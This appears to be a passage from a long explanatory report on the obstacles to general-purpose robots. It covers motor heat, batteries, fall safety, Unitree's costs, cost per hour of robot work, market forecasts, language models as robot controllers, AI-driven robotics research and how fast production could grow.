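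The clearest measurements of overheating in a humanoid come from a Japanese team that entered a Unitree G1 in the August 2026 robot games in Beijing. At first, the robot's overheating protection stopped its motors after about 50 metres of running, and it fell. The team added metal plates to conduct heat away, trained the running policy to use less torque at the hips and capped the speed (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*). The robot then ran 100 metres in 24.3 seconds and 1,500 metres in 7 minutes 44 seconds.

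Heat still limited the robot's speed in every race. In the 100 metres, the hottest motor driver (the electronics that feed current to a motor) went from 52°C to 120°C in 22 seconds, and the robot had to slow down. Small electronic parts can evidently overheat in seconds under a heavy load, though the actuator around them takes many minutes to warm up. In the 1,500 metres, the temperature peaked at 119°C, one degree below the point where the robot would have slowed. Only seven of the 35 entrants finished that race, though Inami and colleagues don't blame heat for the other 28.

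Few jobs involve sprinting, but walking can also overheat a robot. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) tested a four-legged Unitree Go2. It shut down after about two hours of walking with the manufacturer's software and no load, though the battery still had charge. It lasted 19 minutes with an ordinary learned policy and 5 kilograms on its back.

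Ségas and colleagues then trained a new policy on the same robot. A motor's temperature hardly changes during the few seconds of a training attempt, so the policy can't learn much from it. They calculated the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way, and penalised the policy for the hottest ones. The robot learned to walk on straighter legs, which need less torque to support the body, and to spread the work between its joints. It carried the 5 kilograms for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out, and its hottest motor was still 14 degrees below the shutdown temperature.

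Software alone achieved that ninefold improvement because a robot has to stop when any one motor gets too hot, even if the other eleven are cool. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in a robot with wheels on its legs, whose hips overheated under the maker's controller. An arm holding a box has fewer ways to share the load, but it can pull the box closer. Holding the box 30 centimetres from the shoulder instead of 60 halves the torque it demands from the shoulder motor and cuts the resulting heat to a quarter.

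Liquid cooling can remove still more heat. Honor's Lightning, the humanoid that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, ran for 50 minutes with a cooling system that Scientific American traces to the company's smartphones. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* reports a flow of more than four litres a minute. If the coolant is mostly water, that flow can carry off a kilowatt of heat while warming by less than 4 degrees. An Honor engineer told PBS that the technology might later suit industrial robots. However, the pipes and pump add weight, and the system needs power to run.

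### Battery life

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while working shifts last eight to twelve, and McKinsey considers the battery the main obstacle to keeping them at work. The problem is mostly weight. If a robot draws 500 watts on average and its battery pack stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, it needs 10 kilograms of battery to run for four hours and 20 kilograms to run for eight, and its legs have to carry the extra weight.

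Short battery life is probably a less serious problem in a factory than it sounds. A robot that swaps its battery every three hours, in two minutes, loses about 1% of its working time. It needs spare batteries, chargers and a reliable way to make the swap, but no better battery technology. A household robot can recharge between chores.

### When a robot falls on someone

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He argues that small humanoids seem fairly safe, but a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass, so it takes eight times the energy to move and could do far more harm.

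The energy of a fall is the robot's weight times the distance its centre of mass drops. An exact copy at double size would weigh eight times as much and drop twice as far, so it would hit the ground with sixteen times the energy.

Real robots gain less mass with height than exact scaled copies would. In Oke and colleagues' survey, the mass of 20 full-bodied bipeds rose with roughly the 2.27th power of their height. By that rule, a robot twice as tall has 4.8 times the mass and falls with 9.6 times the energy. Brooks's factor of eight is therefore about right, because he left out the height of the fall but overestimated how fast real robots gain mass. He thought the true factor might exceed eight because bigger robots need proportionally thicker legs, but designers seem to have saved weight in other ways.

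Most robots being compared differ in height by less than a factor of two. The Unitree G1, which weighs 35 kilograms and is about 1.3 metres tall, releases roughly 220 joules when it falls over. A 70-kilogram humanoid 1.75 metres tall releases about 600 joules, or 2.7 times as much. That is about the energy of a 20-kilogram sack dropped from three metres, and the robot's metal body is harder than a sack.

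Brooks worries even more about the legs. A walking robot pumps energy into its legs to keep its balance, and if it falls anyway, they can swing into people nearby. When a reader suggested cutting the power as soon as a fall begins, Brooks answered that the legs would still be moving, "like an axe falling on you". Cutting the power is the usual way to make a machine safe in an emergency, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over.

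Arms are easier to make safe, because slowing them down is enough. Kim and colleagues' arm lost about 32 joules at each hammer blow. At a quarter of the speed it would carry a sixteenth of the energy, about 2 joules. But a robot that has to move slowly near people gets less done in an hour.

For now, companies mostly keep people and walking robots apart. Agility's Digit has cameras and laser sensors that cover every direction, but McKinsey reports that it has to work in partly separated areas of Amazon's warehouses. At the time of McKinsey's report, the International Organization for Standardization was still developing ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for such robots. People and robots can't be separated this way in a kitchen, which is another reason to expect walking robots in industry first.

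### What engineers can still change

Better cooling offers the largest gains in continuous torque. Decent airflow removes an estimated two to four times as much heat as still air, according to the post on motor design. Quadrupling the cooling doubles the continuous torque.

Better magnets offer much less. For a given amount of heat, torque is roughly proportional to the magnetic field, and the strongest neodymium magnets on sale already store about 80% of the energy that theory allows. A magnet that reached the theoretical limit would strengthen the field by about 11% and cut the heat by about a fifth for the same torque. Motors have more room to improve in principle, since those in the same post's catalogue reach less than a fifth of the ceiling it calculates for copper wire in a strong magnetic field. But much of that gap comes from the iron, magnets and housing that a real motor needs.

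Heat in shoulders and elbows looks like an engineering problem that good designs have largely solved for loads of about 5 kilograms. Fingers are much closer to a physical limit because they have no room for a wide motor, a fan or coolant pipes. Designers can move the motors into the forearm, accept a weaker grip or let the hand rest between efforts.

No motor can change the energy of a fall, but engineers can make falls rarer, pad the robot or build it lighter. They can also put it on a heavy wheeled base so that it stays upright when someone cuts the power, but then it can't climb stairs.

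## What robots cost, and what their work costs

The mid-2000s humanoid in Ludovic Righetti's lab cost around $1 million when it was new. An equivalent machine from a big Chinese maker now costs about $50,000, according to Hindustan Times. That is a fall of about 14% a year over about twenty years, or more after adjusting for inflation. Unitree's average price fell much faster, by 72% between 2023 and 2025.

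Both of these are prices. The cost of making a robot limits how much further prices can fall, and a company's decision to buy one for real work depends on the cost per hour of that work.

### Unitree's prices and Unitree's costs

Unitree listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2026, so it had to publish its accounts. The figures in the table come from Unitree's prospectus, except for the average cost, which is the cost of the humanoids divided by the number sold.

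| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Average cost | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 yuan | 73,200 yuan | 87.7% |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 yuan | 80,100 yuan | 69.3% |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 yuan | 61,300 yuan | 63.2% |

Unitree's price per robot fell by 72%, but its cost per robot fell by only 16%, so nearly all of the price drop came from lower profit on each robot. Unitree warns in its prospectus that the five robots from 2023 aren't comparable with later ones, because hardly anyone else was selling humanoids and it could charge a lot. Without those five, lower profit still explains 80% of the drop between 2024 and 2025, when the price fell by 94,000 yuan and the cost by 19,000.

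Even the fall in cost is partly due to Unitree selling smaller robots. The 2023 robots were all full-size H1s. In May 2024 the company launched the smaller G1, which has a lower price and unit cost than the H1 (Zheng 2026, *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). The even smaller R1 followed in 2025. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* gives starting prices of 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) for the G1 and 29,900 yuan (about $4,300) for the R1 Air.

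Unitree's finance chief told investors that the company had also saved money in production and purchasing. That is plausible, because the average cost of its four-legged robots fell by 39% over the same two years, although the company was also selling more of a cheaper model in that line. The averages don't show how much of the decline came from cheaper parts and how much from selling smaller robots.

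Full-size humanoids are still expensive. According to the prospectus, UBTech, a Chinese rival, sold 1,079 of them in 2025. If those sales made up all of UBTech's humanoid revenue, the average price was about 760,000 yuan ($105,000). McKinsey estimates that today's prototypes cost $150,000 to $500,000 and thinks that must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 for humanoids to compete with human labour in most industries. Robots for homes and shops may have to be cheaper still. Unitree already sells humanoids for less than $10,000, but McKinsey says they can carry almost nothing and have limited safety features.

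Unitree could cut its average price by another third, with no fall in production costs, and still have a gross margin of about 45%. It may have to cut prices, since its prospectus warns that weaker demand for rented robots could lead to price competition. The prospectus also reports that profit before one-off items fell by 53% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, even though revenue rose by 68%. In a price war, falling prices would not be good evidence that robots were getting cheaper to build.

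### Where the money goes

McKinsey's *Will embodied AI create robotic coworkers?* puts the cost of manufacturing a humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. It cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that roller screws and reducers (gearboxes) make up about 33% of the total cost of a robot's parts. McKinsey doesn't explain how the bank worked this out, but the price of the screws makes it believable. Each screw costs $1,350 to $2,700, so a humanoid with 14 of them would need $18,900 to $37,800 for screws alone. That would take up nearly all of the budget for a $20,000 robot, or exceed it.

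Unitree mostly avoids this expense by designing and building its own joints, with planetary gears instead of screws. Its accounts give a second breakdown, based on what it actually bought in 2025 for all its products, including four-legged robots. The last column of the table gives rough amounts for an average humanoid, using the same shares and assuming that materials are 82% of its cost, as they are across the company.

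| Parts | Share of purchases | Per humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Machined, cast and plastic parts, and fasteners | 51% | $3,500 |
| Electronic components, such as chips and circuit boards | 22% | $1,600 |
| Electrical parts, such as batteries and wiring | 22% | $1,500 |
| Everything else, including packaging | 5% | $300 |

The two breakdowns can't be matched line by line. JPMorgan counts a gearbox as one part, but Unitree buys the pieces and assembles them, so the cost of its actuators is spread over several rows. Its sensor costs are spread out too, because it makes its own laser scanners. Still, precisely shaped metal is a large expense in both.

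The battery adds little to a robot's cost. A pack that stores two kilowatt-hours, enough to run a 500-watt robot for four hours, would cost $600 even at $300 per kilowatt-hour. Hands can add much more. A pair of Unitree's 22-joint hands costs about $13,000, more than the starting price of the company's G1 humanoid, so the cheapest humanoids can hardly include them.

Direct labour is 8% of Unitree's costs. If robots did all the assembly at no cost, the company's robots would cost 8% less to make, although robots in its suppliers' factories could also cut the price of parts. Unitree doesn't own much machinery either. It built nearly 32,000 robots in 2025, most of them four-legged, with equipment that cost 13 million yuan, or less than $2 million. Contractors do some of the machining, moulding and motor winding.

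This is easier in China, where robot makers have many suppliers nearby. North American companies tend to design their own actuators, which McKinsey considers slower and more expensive, though it may produce better robots. Many actuators and touch sensors come from only a few factories, often Chinese ones, so Western companies that buy them risk being cut off. McKinsey also reports shortages of roller screws and late deliveries of torque sensors. Most humanoids use custom parts with no common standard, so a maker that runs out of one often can't substitute another company's. Unitree's five largest suppliers provide only 23% of its purchases, but one missing part, even a cheap one, can stop a production line.

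### How much cheaper robots get as companies make more

For many manufactured goods, unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright described this pattern for aircraft in 1936. The percentage is the learning rate, r, and the rule is:

C = C₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ, where n = log₂(Q/Q₀)

Here C₀ is the unit cost when companies have made Q₀ robots in total, C is the cost when they have made Q, and n is the number of doublings in between.

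Suppose a robot now costs $50,000 to make and the cost has to fall to $20,000, or 40% of that. At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 0.8. Since 0.8 to the power of 4.1 is about 0.4, this takes 4.1 doublings, which means cumulative output has to grow about 17-fold. The last column of the table starts from 60,000 humanoids, roughly what Counterpoint's counts for 2025 and 2026 imply.

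| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Multiple of cumulative output | Humanoids made by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1 | 17 | 1 million |
| 15% | 5.6 | 50 | 3 million |
| 10% | 8.7 | 415 | 25 million |

The learning rate affects the date less than it affects the output required. If cumulative output doubled every year, the cost of a robot would fall to $20,000 in about four years at a 20% learning rate and in about nine years at 10%. But output can't keep doubling forever, and the later doublings would require enormous factories.

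Unitree's accounts allow a rough check on the learning rate. The company had built 554 humanoids by the end of 2024 and 6,270 by the end of 2025, which is 3.5 doublings. The average cost fell by 23%, or only about 7% per doubling, even though smaller models helped lower the average. At that rate, cutting the cost from $50,000 to $20,000 would take about 4,000 times the cumulative output.

That is probably too pessimistic, because Unitree's humanoids share parts with its four-legged robots, so the company already had a lot of practice making those parts. It sold 33,294 four-legged robots between 2023 and 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). If we count every legged robot it has built since the start of 2023, its cumulative output only roughly quadrupled in 2025, and the learning rate is 13%. One year of data from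 one company is too little to establish a learning rate, but neither figure supports assuming 20%. Cost curves also have a mixed record as forecasts, even for products with decades of data.

The rule applies to the cost of making a product, not to how well the product works. Costs fall because workers waste less material, engineers simplify the design, and suppliers invest in better tools, but these changes don't make a robot better at tasks such as peeling an orange. If a company doubles its output of a robot that drops one item in 25, the robot will get slightly cheaper but will still drop items at the same rate.

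More robots can produce more training data, but ability doesn't rise by a fixed amount each time production doubles. Improving a robot can also make it more expensive. A new hand with twenty joints starts near the beginning of its own cost curve, no matter how many legs the company has already made.

### What an hour of work costs

A $50,000 robot that wears out after 12,000 hours of work costs about $4 an hour. That is three years of two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year. An American warehouse worker costs an employer perhaps $30 an hour with benefits, and a Chinese factory worker perhaps a quarter of that, so at $4 the robot looks cheap almost anywhere.

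But the robot itself accounts for only about $20 of every $100 that companies spend on deploying robots today, according to Ani Kelkar, a partner at McKinsey, whom Jacobs cites in *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*. The rest goes on installation and on safety systems that protect people from fast, heavy equipment. If that ratio applied to a $50,000 humanoid, the total would be $250,000, or about $21 an hour. If the robot also worked at half a person's speed, it would cost about $42 to do what a person does in an hour.

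Kelkar's ratio comes from the robots companies use today. Humanoids might avoid some of the expense because they are lighter (Tesla's Optimus weighs about 57 kilograms), but a walking robot that light can still hurt someone if it falls. The safety equipment may also outlast the robot. If one installation served three robots in turn, the cost would drop from $21 an hour to just under $10.

Repairs and human help add to the cost. McKinsey says each repair to a humanoid may cost up to $1,000, including shipping and a technician's time. The table assumes one such repair every 500 hours. It also assumes that an attendant paid $25 an hour steps in 3.6 times an hour, for two minutes each time. That is how often a robot with Galbot's pace and a 96% success rate would need help.

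| Expense | Cost per hour of robot work |
|---|---|
| Robot ($50,000) | $4.17 |
| Installation and safety ($200,000) | $16.67 |
| Interventions | $3.00 |
| Repairs | $2.00 |
| Electricity (500 watts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour) | $0.08 |
| Total | $25.92 |

At half human speed, the total comes to about $52 for an hour's worth of human work. At a quarter of human speed, which is as fast as Physical Intelligence's robots managed on most of Holson's tasks, it would be $104. Replacing the hands could add about $26 for every hour the robot works, if a pair costs $12,000 and lasts only six weeks, as the report about Tesla's supply chain suggests.

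Making the robot cheaper barely changes these totals. If its price fell from $50,000 to $20,000, the $52 would drop to about $47. Doubling its speed would cut the $52 to $26, and doing without the special installation would cut it to about $18. A robot that worked at human speed, needed no special installation and rarely failed or broke would cost about $5 an hour at today's price. So for factory work, the robot's speed, safety and reliability matter much more than the slow fall in price from $50,000 to $20,000 as more robots are made.

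Price matters more in homes, where it is spread over fewer hours of work. At two hours a day, a household robot would take more than 16 years to work 12,000 hours. If its owner replaced it after five years, a $20,000 robot would cost about $5.50 an hour and a $50,000 one nearly $14. If the robot worked at half a person's speed, it would cost twice as much to do what a person does in an hour.

Current prices for household robot services are a poor guide to these costs. Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour for cleaning, and at that rate a $50,000 robot would earn back its price in about 830 hours if there were no other costs. Asimov, a rival in San Francisco, wants data, so it sends a human cleaner covered in sensors and charges nothing for the first three hours and from $10 an hour after that. Remote operation could keep down the cost of human help for robots, and some companies already pay workers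 in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots. A remote worker who earns $5 an hour and oversees four robots adds $1.25 to the hourly cost of each. A service that used such workers could be profitable well before its robots could work alone.

### What the market forecasts assume

Jacobs reports that FEV Consulting, which advises robot makers, expects about one million humanoids to be at work worldwide by 2035. Musk has said that Tesla alone could be making a million a year by 2030. Morgan Stanley expects nearly one billion humanoids by 2050.

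Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion humanoids in 2050 and FEV's forecast of a million in 2035 imply similar growth rates. Starting from the roughly 16,000 that Counterpoint counted in 2025, the number in use would have to grow by 56% a year to match Morgan Stanley's forecast and by 51% a year to match FEV's. Small changes in the rate make a large difference over 25 years. If growth averaged 46% a year instead of 56%, there would be about 200 million humanoids in 2050.

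Demand for robots can be estimated from the work they would do, which a growth rate doesn't take into account. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. If each works 2,000 hours a year and half of that work is physical, people do about 3.5 trillion hours of paid physical work a year. A robot that works 4,000 hours a year at half human speed does the equivalent of 2,000 human hours, so one billion robots would do 57% of that work. If they could do only 1% of it at an acceptable cost, there would be work for 17.5 million robots.

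The total therefore depends most on the share of work that robots can do. Housework would add to the demand, and robots that worked as fast as people would halve the number needed for the same work. A lower price helps only where a robot can already do the job but costs slightly too much.

McKinsey's base case for general-purpose robots of all shapes is a market of about $370 billion by 2040, with around half of that in China. If this is annual spending on the robots themselves, it would buy about 15 million at $25,000 each or 3.7 million at $100,000. McKinsey says the forecast assumes, among other things, that robots will run on their own for twice as long and that their hands will become much cheaper and tougher. Because the forecast assumes these improvements, it isn't evidence that they will happen.

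Forecasts of how many robots will be in use also depend on how long each one lasts. If a billion robots each wore out after 12,000 hours, or three years at two shifts a day, factories would have to build about 333 million a year just to replace them, more than three times the number of motor vehicles the world makes each year. If they lasted ten years, factories would have to build 100 million a year, about the same as the number of vehicles.

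## Whether faster progress in AI brings robots sooner

Most forecasts of general-purpose robots extend past trends, such as the growth of datasets or the decades that self-driving cars took. Human engineers did the work behind those trends. If AI can now plan robots' jobs, write their control code, design experiments and improve simulators, robots should arrive sooner than rates measured before 2026 imply.

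How much sooner faster AI progress brings robots depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and AI makes thinking s times faster, the project takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time. With p at 60% and thinking ten times faster, a ten-year project takes 4.6 years. Even if thinking took no time, the project would take four years. Two people who agree about how fast AI is improving can still disagree by years about when robots will arrive, because they disagree about p.

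### Language models as robot controllers

In July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues) tested how well general-purpose language models could steer a simulated arm directly. The best one completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. When Robocurve, an independent tester, had models put a block in a bowl, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

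Astra also beat models made for robots. In an Nvidia test on simulated manipulation tasks, it succeeded 74.8% of the time without fine-tuning on robot data, while the best specialised model on the leaderboard had managed 51.0% (unwire.hk, *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon later reached 85.6% on the same tasks by writing Python code to move the arm (*When the World Is the Test Suite*, 2026). Persuaded by such results, OpenAI dissolved its separate robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026).

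Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a harder test from November. Language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models wrote and ran code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. For each task, a model got five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

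The ten tasks were to play a melody on a toy piano, deliver checkmate in one move, add a number on an abacus, carry a box to a shelf, put a dish in a dishwasher, load a washing machine, fit a part onto a cart, pour water through a coffee dripper, water some plants, and walk to a goal without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the nine models, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the piano, abacus and cart tasks. But the nine models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

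Grasping was the common weakness. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever a robot got the box onto the shelf, it had pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, though they knew it was fragile. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes Rodney Brooks as saying that "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". The Nvidia test suggests that his claim was too sweeping, but the results with the dishes and the laundry fit it quite well.

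The models also struggle with long jobs. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that the best ones complete about a third of simulated tasks with eight to ten steps, which implies a success rate of nearly 90% per step. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes a test of nine models on 16 complete workflows in settings such as cafés, shops and laboratories. The best model finished five workflows with free-floating grippers, but none of the models finished any when they had to control a simulated two-armed robot.

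Speed and price are further problems. In the Nvidia test, the version of Astra that scored 74.8% cost about $36 in computing per successful task. A cheaper version, which scored 66.3%, cost about $2 but took 18.6 seconds per decision. That delay is tolerable for an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance. Berman and colleagues found that language models produced one command every few seconds, so a smaller, faster network has to control balance.

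These weaknesses may not last long. GPT-6 Astra averaged 46 points out of 100 on the humanoid test, including partial credit, and its successor, released less than three months later, averaged 71. Better control software also helps. Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, then kept the same model but used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build controls that let Astra send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports that successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to four, and the computing cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

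*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) argues that using language models to control robots could speed up the whole field. Companies now tailor a robot's intelligence to its body, which takes slow, deliberate engineering. A language model runs in a data centre and can control any machine that exposes its cameras and motors over the internet, so a robot that is of little use today could become useful after a software update. That makes existing robots more valuable, although a software update can't improve hardware such as their fingers.

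### AI that does robotics research

A language model too slow to control a robot can still train the network that does. Reinforcement learning requires someone to write a reward, the rule that scores each attempt, and experts usually have to redo this whenever the task or the robot changes. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) presents a set of AI agents that do the whole job from a request in ordinary language. *Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn descriptions into detailed simulated rooms for robots to practice in.

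The best evidence that this works outside simulation comes from *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents real two-armed robots to experiment on. People first helped the agents build software that could reset each task and check whether an attempt had worked. The agents then worked without help, reading papers, changing the training code, running trials and studying the failures. They got the robots to put pins into 4-millimetre holes and cut zip ties within eight tries 99% of the time.

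The same experiments show how the physical world slows the agents down. All three AI agents learned to push a T-shaped block into position in simulation, but two failed with real robots, where friction and the robots themselves varied from trial to trial. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time for the block task from about five hours to two, and for the pin task from over 90 minutes to about 40. The research went only a little over twice as fast because the agents spent more time reading one another's results while the robots stood idle. The method also suits tasks that a robot can undo, such as putting a pin in a hole.

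AI has also begun to design hardware. In *Task2Hand* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent designed a robot hand for turning objects in its grasp. Between July and September 2026, the agent tested 74 candidates in a physics simulator, starting with the tests that needed the least computation. People made decisions only when the evidence was mixed or the agent got stuck. The final hand has four fingers and 16 independent joints. In simulation, it turned a cylinder successfully 71% of the time, compared with 52% for an established research hand with the same number of motors.

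When tests governed the agent's further refinements, the hand still caught a dropped object in 164 of 165 trials, compared with 14 when the agent refined it without them. An AI designer evidently needs frequent checks against physics, and simulated checks are cheap. But the simulated results don't show whether this hand's gears would survive a month of work, and the team had made only one prototype. *BRIDGE* (2026) observes that most earlier work on designing a robot's body and control together never left simulation and often ignored whether anyone could manufacture the result.

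Even people impressed by the pace of AI often expect robots to take a long time to arrive. Digi24's *„Vor avea un impact economic uluitor* summarises an article in The Economist that says language models' ability with robots is doubling every two months by some measures. The same article forecasts that the first few hundred thousand humanoids will reach American kitchens and laundry rooms over the next 5 to 15 years.

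### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks thinks people make bad forecasts because they jump between four processes that run at very different speeds. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, lists them as follows:

1. Research takes ten to twenty years to turn a new idea into a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. The first mathematical model of a neuron dates from 1943, but neural networks didn't overtake other methods of labelling images until 2012, and today's language models took about another decade.
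2. Hype can build up in months. No bus in San Francisco advertised AI agents in mid-2025, and soon afterwards Brooks could hardly find an AI advertisement on a bus that was about anything else.
3. Deployment at scale takes 20 years or more, even for software. Bell Labs started developing Unix in 1969, a free version called Linux followed in 1991, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. Hardware takes longer. Nearly forty years after Dickmanns's self-driving van, Waymo's fleet is still tiny next to the number of cars in San Francisco.
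4. Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of deployment at scale, as it did for electricity in homes, air travel and shipping containers.

By this reckoning, a robot that reached wide use in 2040 would reshape the economy around 2090.

A reader objected in the comments that the cycles seem to be getting shorter. The car took 50 years to become commonplace, he wrote, but with generative AI it might now take ten. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, like everyone in Brooks's examples, and wanted to be alive at a special moment in history.

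Most of Brooks's reply is about the reader's motives, which have no bearing on whether the reader is right. Its one argument is that people have often believed their own time was exceptional and have usually been wrong. That is a good reason to start out sceptical, but the reader had asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, and Brooks didn't compare old cycles with new ones.

There is some evidence that newer technologies spread faster. About half of American homes had a telephone 70 years after its invention, whereas most American adults had a smartphone six years after the first iPhone. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years, far less than the 20 years Brooks gives for software. But smartphones had the advantage of existing phone networks, and ChatGPT ran on devices people already owned. Robots fall between the telephone and these newer products. They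 can use motors, batteries and cameras developed for other products, but someone still has to build each robot and persuade a customer to make room for it.

AI seems most likely to shorten Brooks's first time scale, since research requires the most thinking. It seems less likely to shorten his third and fourth, which involve factories, repairs, customers and habits.

### Thinking and waiting

The table ranks the bottlenecks roughly from those that are mostly thinking to those that are mostly waiting.

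| Bottleneck | What faster AI can speed up | What still takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and unfamiliar places | Training methods, planning, noticing failures | Trials in real homes and workplaces |
| Training data | Simulated scenes, labelling, choosing what to record | Recording people and robots at work |
| Motors and heat | Control that spreads the load, better cooling designs | Tests that last hours, and a hard limit in the fingers |
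| Touch | Interpreting the signals | Recording touch, making sensors that last |
| Cost | Simpler designs, fewer interventions | Building factories and suppliers |
| Hands | Choosing joints, gears and materials | Making the parts and wearing them out |
| Safety around people | Predicting and softening falls | Accident-free hours, certification |

More robots can shorten some of this waiting even if AI can't. To be 95% confident that its robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours, a company needs to run them for about three million hours without one. A single robot working 4,000 hours a year would take 750 years, while a thousand robots would take nine months. But the company would need permission to put a thousand robots near people before it had the evidence that they are safe.

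### A hand with a two-year life test

Wear is harder to deal with. Suppose a company wants a hand that lasts two years in a warehouse. It spends six months on the design, three making the parts, 24 on a life test and three working out what failed, which adds up to three years. If AI cuts the design and failure analysis from nine months in total to one, the cycle still takes 28 months. A hand that needs three such cycles would take seven years instead of nine.

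The company can shorten the test itself. At 9,000 grasps a day, a hand makes about 6.6 million grasps in two years. A test rig that makes one every four seconds around the clock would reach that number in ten months. Simple parts can be tested faster still. Hindustan Times reports that Reflex wants its wires to withstand 20 million bends, which would take less than eight months to test at one bend a second. But the motors of the low-cost ORCA hand needed fans to cool them even at one grasp every four seconds, and rubber and grease age with time however often the hand closes.

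Overloading the hand saves more time. The life of a ball bearing falls with roughly the cube of the load, so doubling the load should produce 24 months of bearing wear in three. But a fingertip or gear tooth could break under the double load in a way it never would in normal use, or something unrelated to load could fail first. Running a hundred hands for a week adds up to nearly two years of use, which is enough to find many random faults but none of the wear that starts in a hand's second year.

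AI can help choose these tests and predict how long a hand will last from early signs of wear, but it helps much less with faults that nobody has seen before. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time, according to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*. A simulator would have predicted this only if someone had thought to model the chip's mounting.

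Today's robot hands are quick to test because they fail quickly. If a hand now lasts six weeks and each new version lasts twice as long, the fourth version will last 96 weeks. Wearing out each version takes 12, 24, 48 and then 96 weeks, or about three and a half years in total, even if AI designs every version overnight. Overload tests that run eight times faster would cut that to about five months. So the time AI can save on hands depends heavily on whether engineers can trust accelerated tests. A company in a hurry could also sell the hand before the test ends and pay to replace any that break.

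### How fast production could grow

Once a robot works, companies have to make it in large numbers. Some of the fastest increases in production of complicated machines give an idea of how quickly they could do this.

| Product | Start | End | Average time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Model T | About 10,700 in 1909 | About 500,000 in 1916 | 15 months |
| American aircraft | About 12,800 in 1940 | About 96,300 in 1944 | 16 months |
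| Tesla cars | About 22,500 in 2013 | About 1.8 million in 2023 | 19 months |

Humanoid shipments are currently growing much faster. They nearly quadrupled in the year to the first half of 2026, which means they doubled about every six months, though such growth is easier from a small base. If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, companies will ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026. Output would then have to double 4.2 times to reach a million a year, which would take about two years at the current pace and about six at the pace of wartime aircraft production. Musk's figure of a million a year from Tesla alone by 2030 would require output to double every eleven months, even if Tesla started with the whole industry's output.

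The world makes about 100 million vehicles a year, and a 1.5-tonne car weighs as much as 26 Optimus robots, so by weight that output equals about 2.6 billion robots. But a car plant can't easily switch from stamping doors to grinding roller screws and finger gears, and McKinsey already reports a shortage of the screws. AI could help redesign robots around parts that are easier to make, which would probably raise output more than assembling the existing designs faster.

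In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought estimate that fully automated factories using today's physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year, and faster as the technology improved. They assume that AI does all the thinking and robots do all the manual work, including in the mines and at the suppliers. Their estimate therefore describes how quickly general-purpose robots could multiply once they exist. That growth can't make the first ones arrive sooner, because people have to build those.

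## How earlier forecasts about robots turned out

For at least sixty years, people have predicted when general-purpose robots would arrive, and many of the predicted dates have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 robots could weld and paint cars, but people still did most of the assembly.

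Simon did better at predicting the order of events. In a 1960 essay, he expected engineers to automate flexible thinking long before flexible eyes, hands and legs.

### A robot in every home

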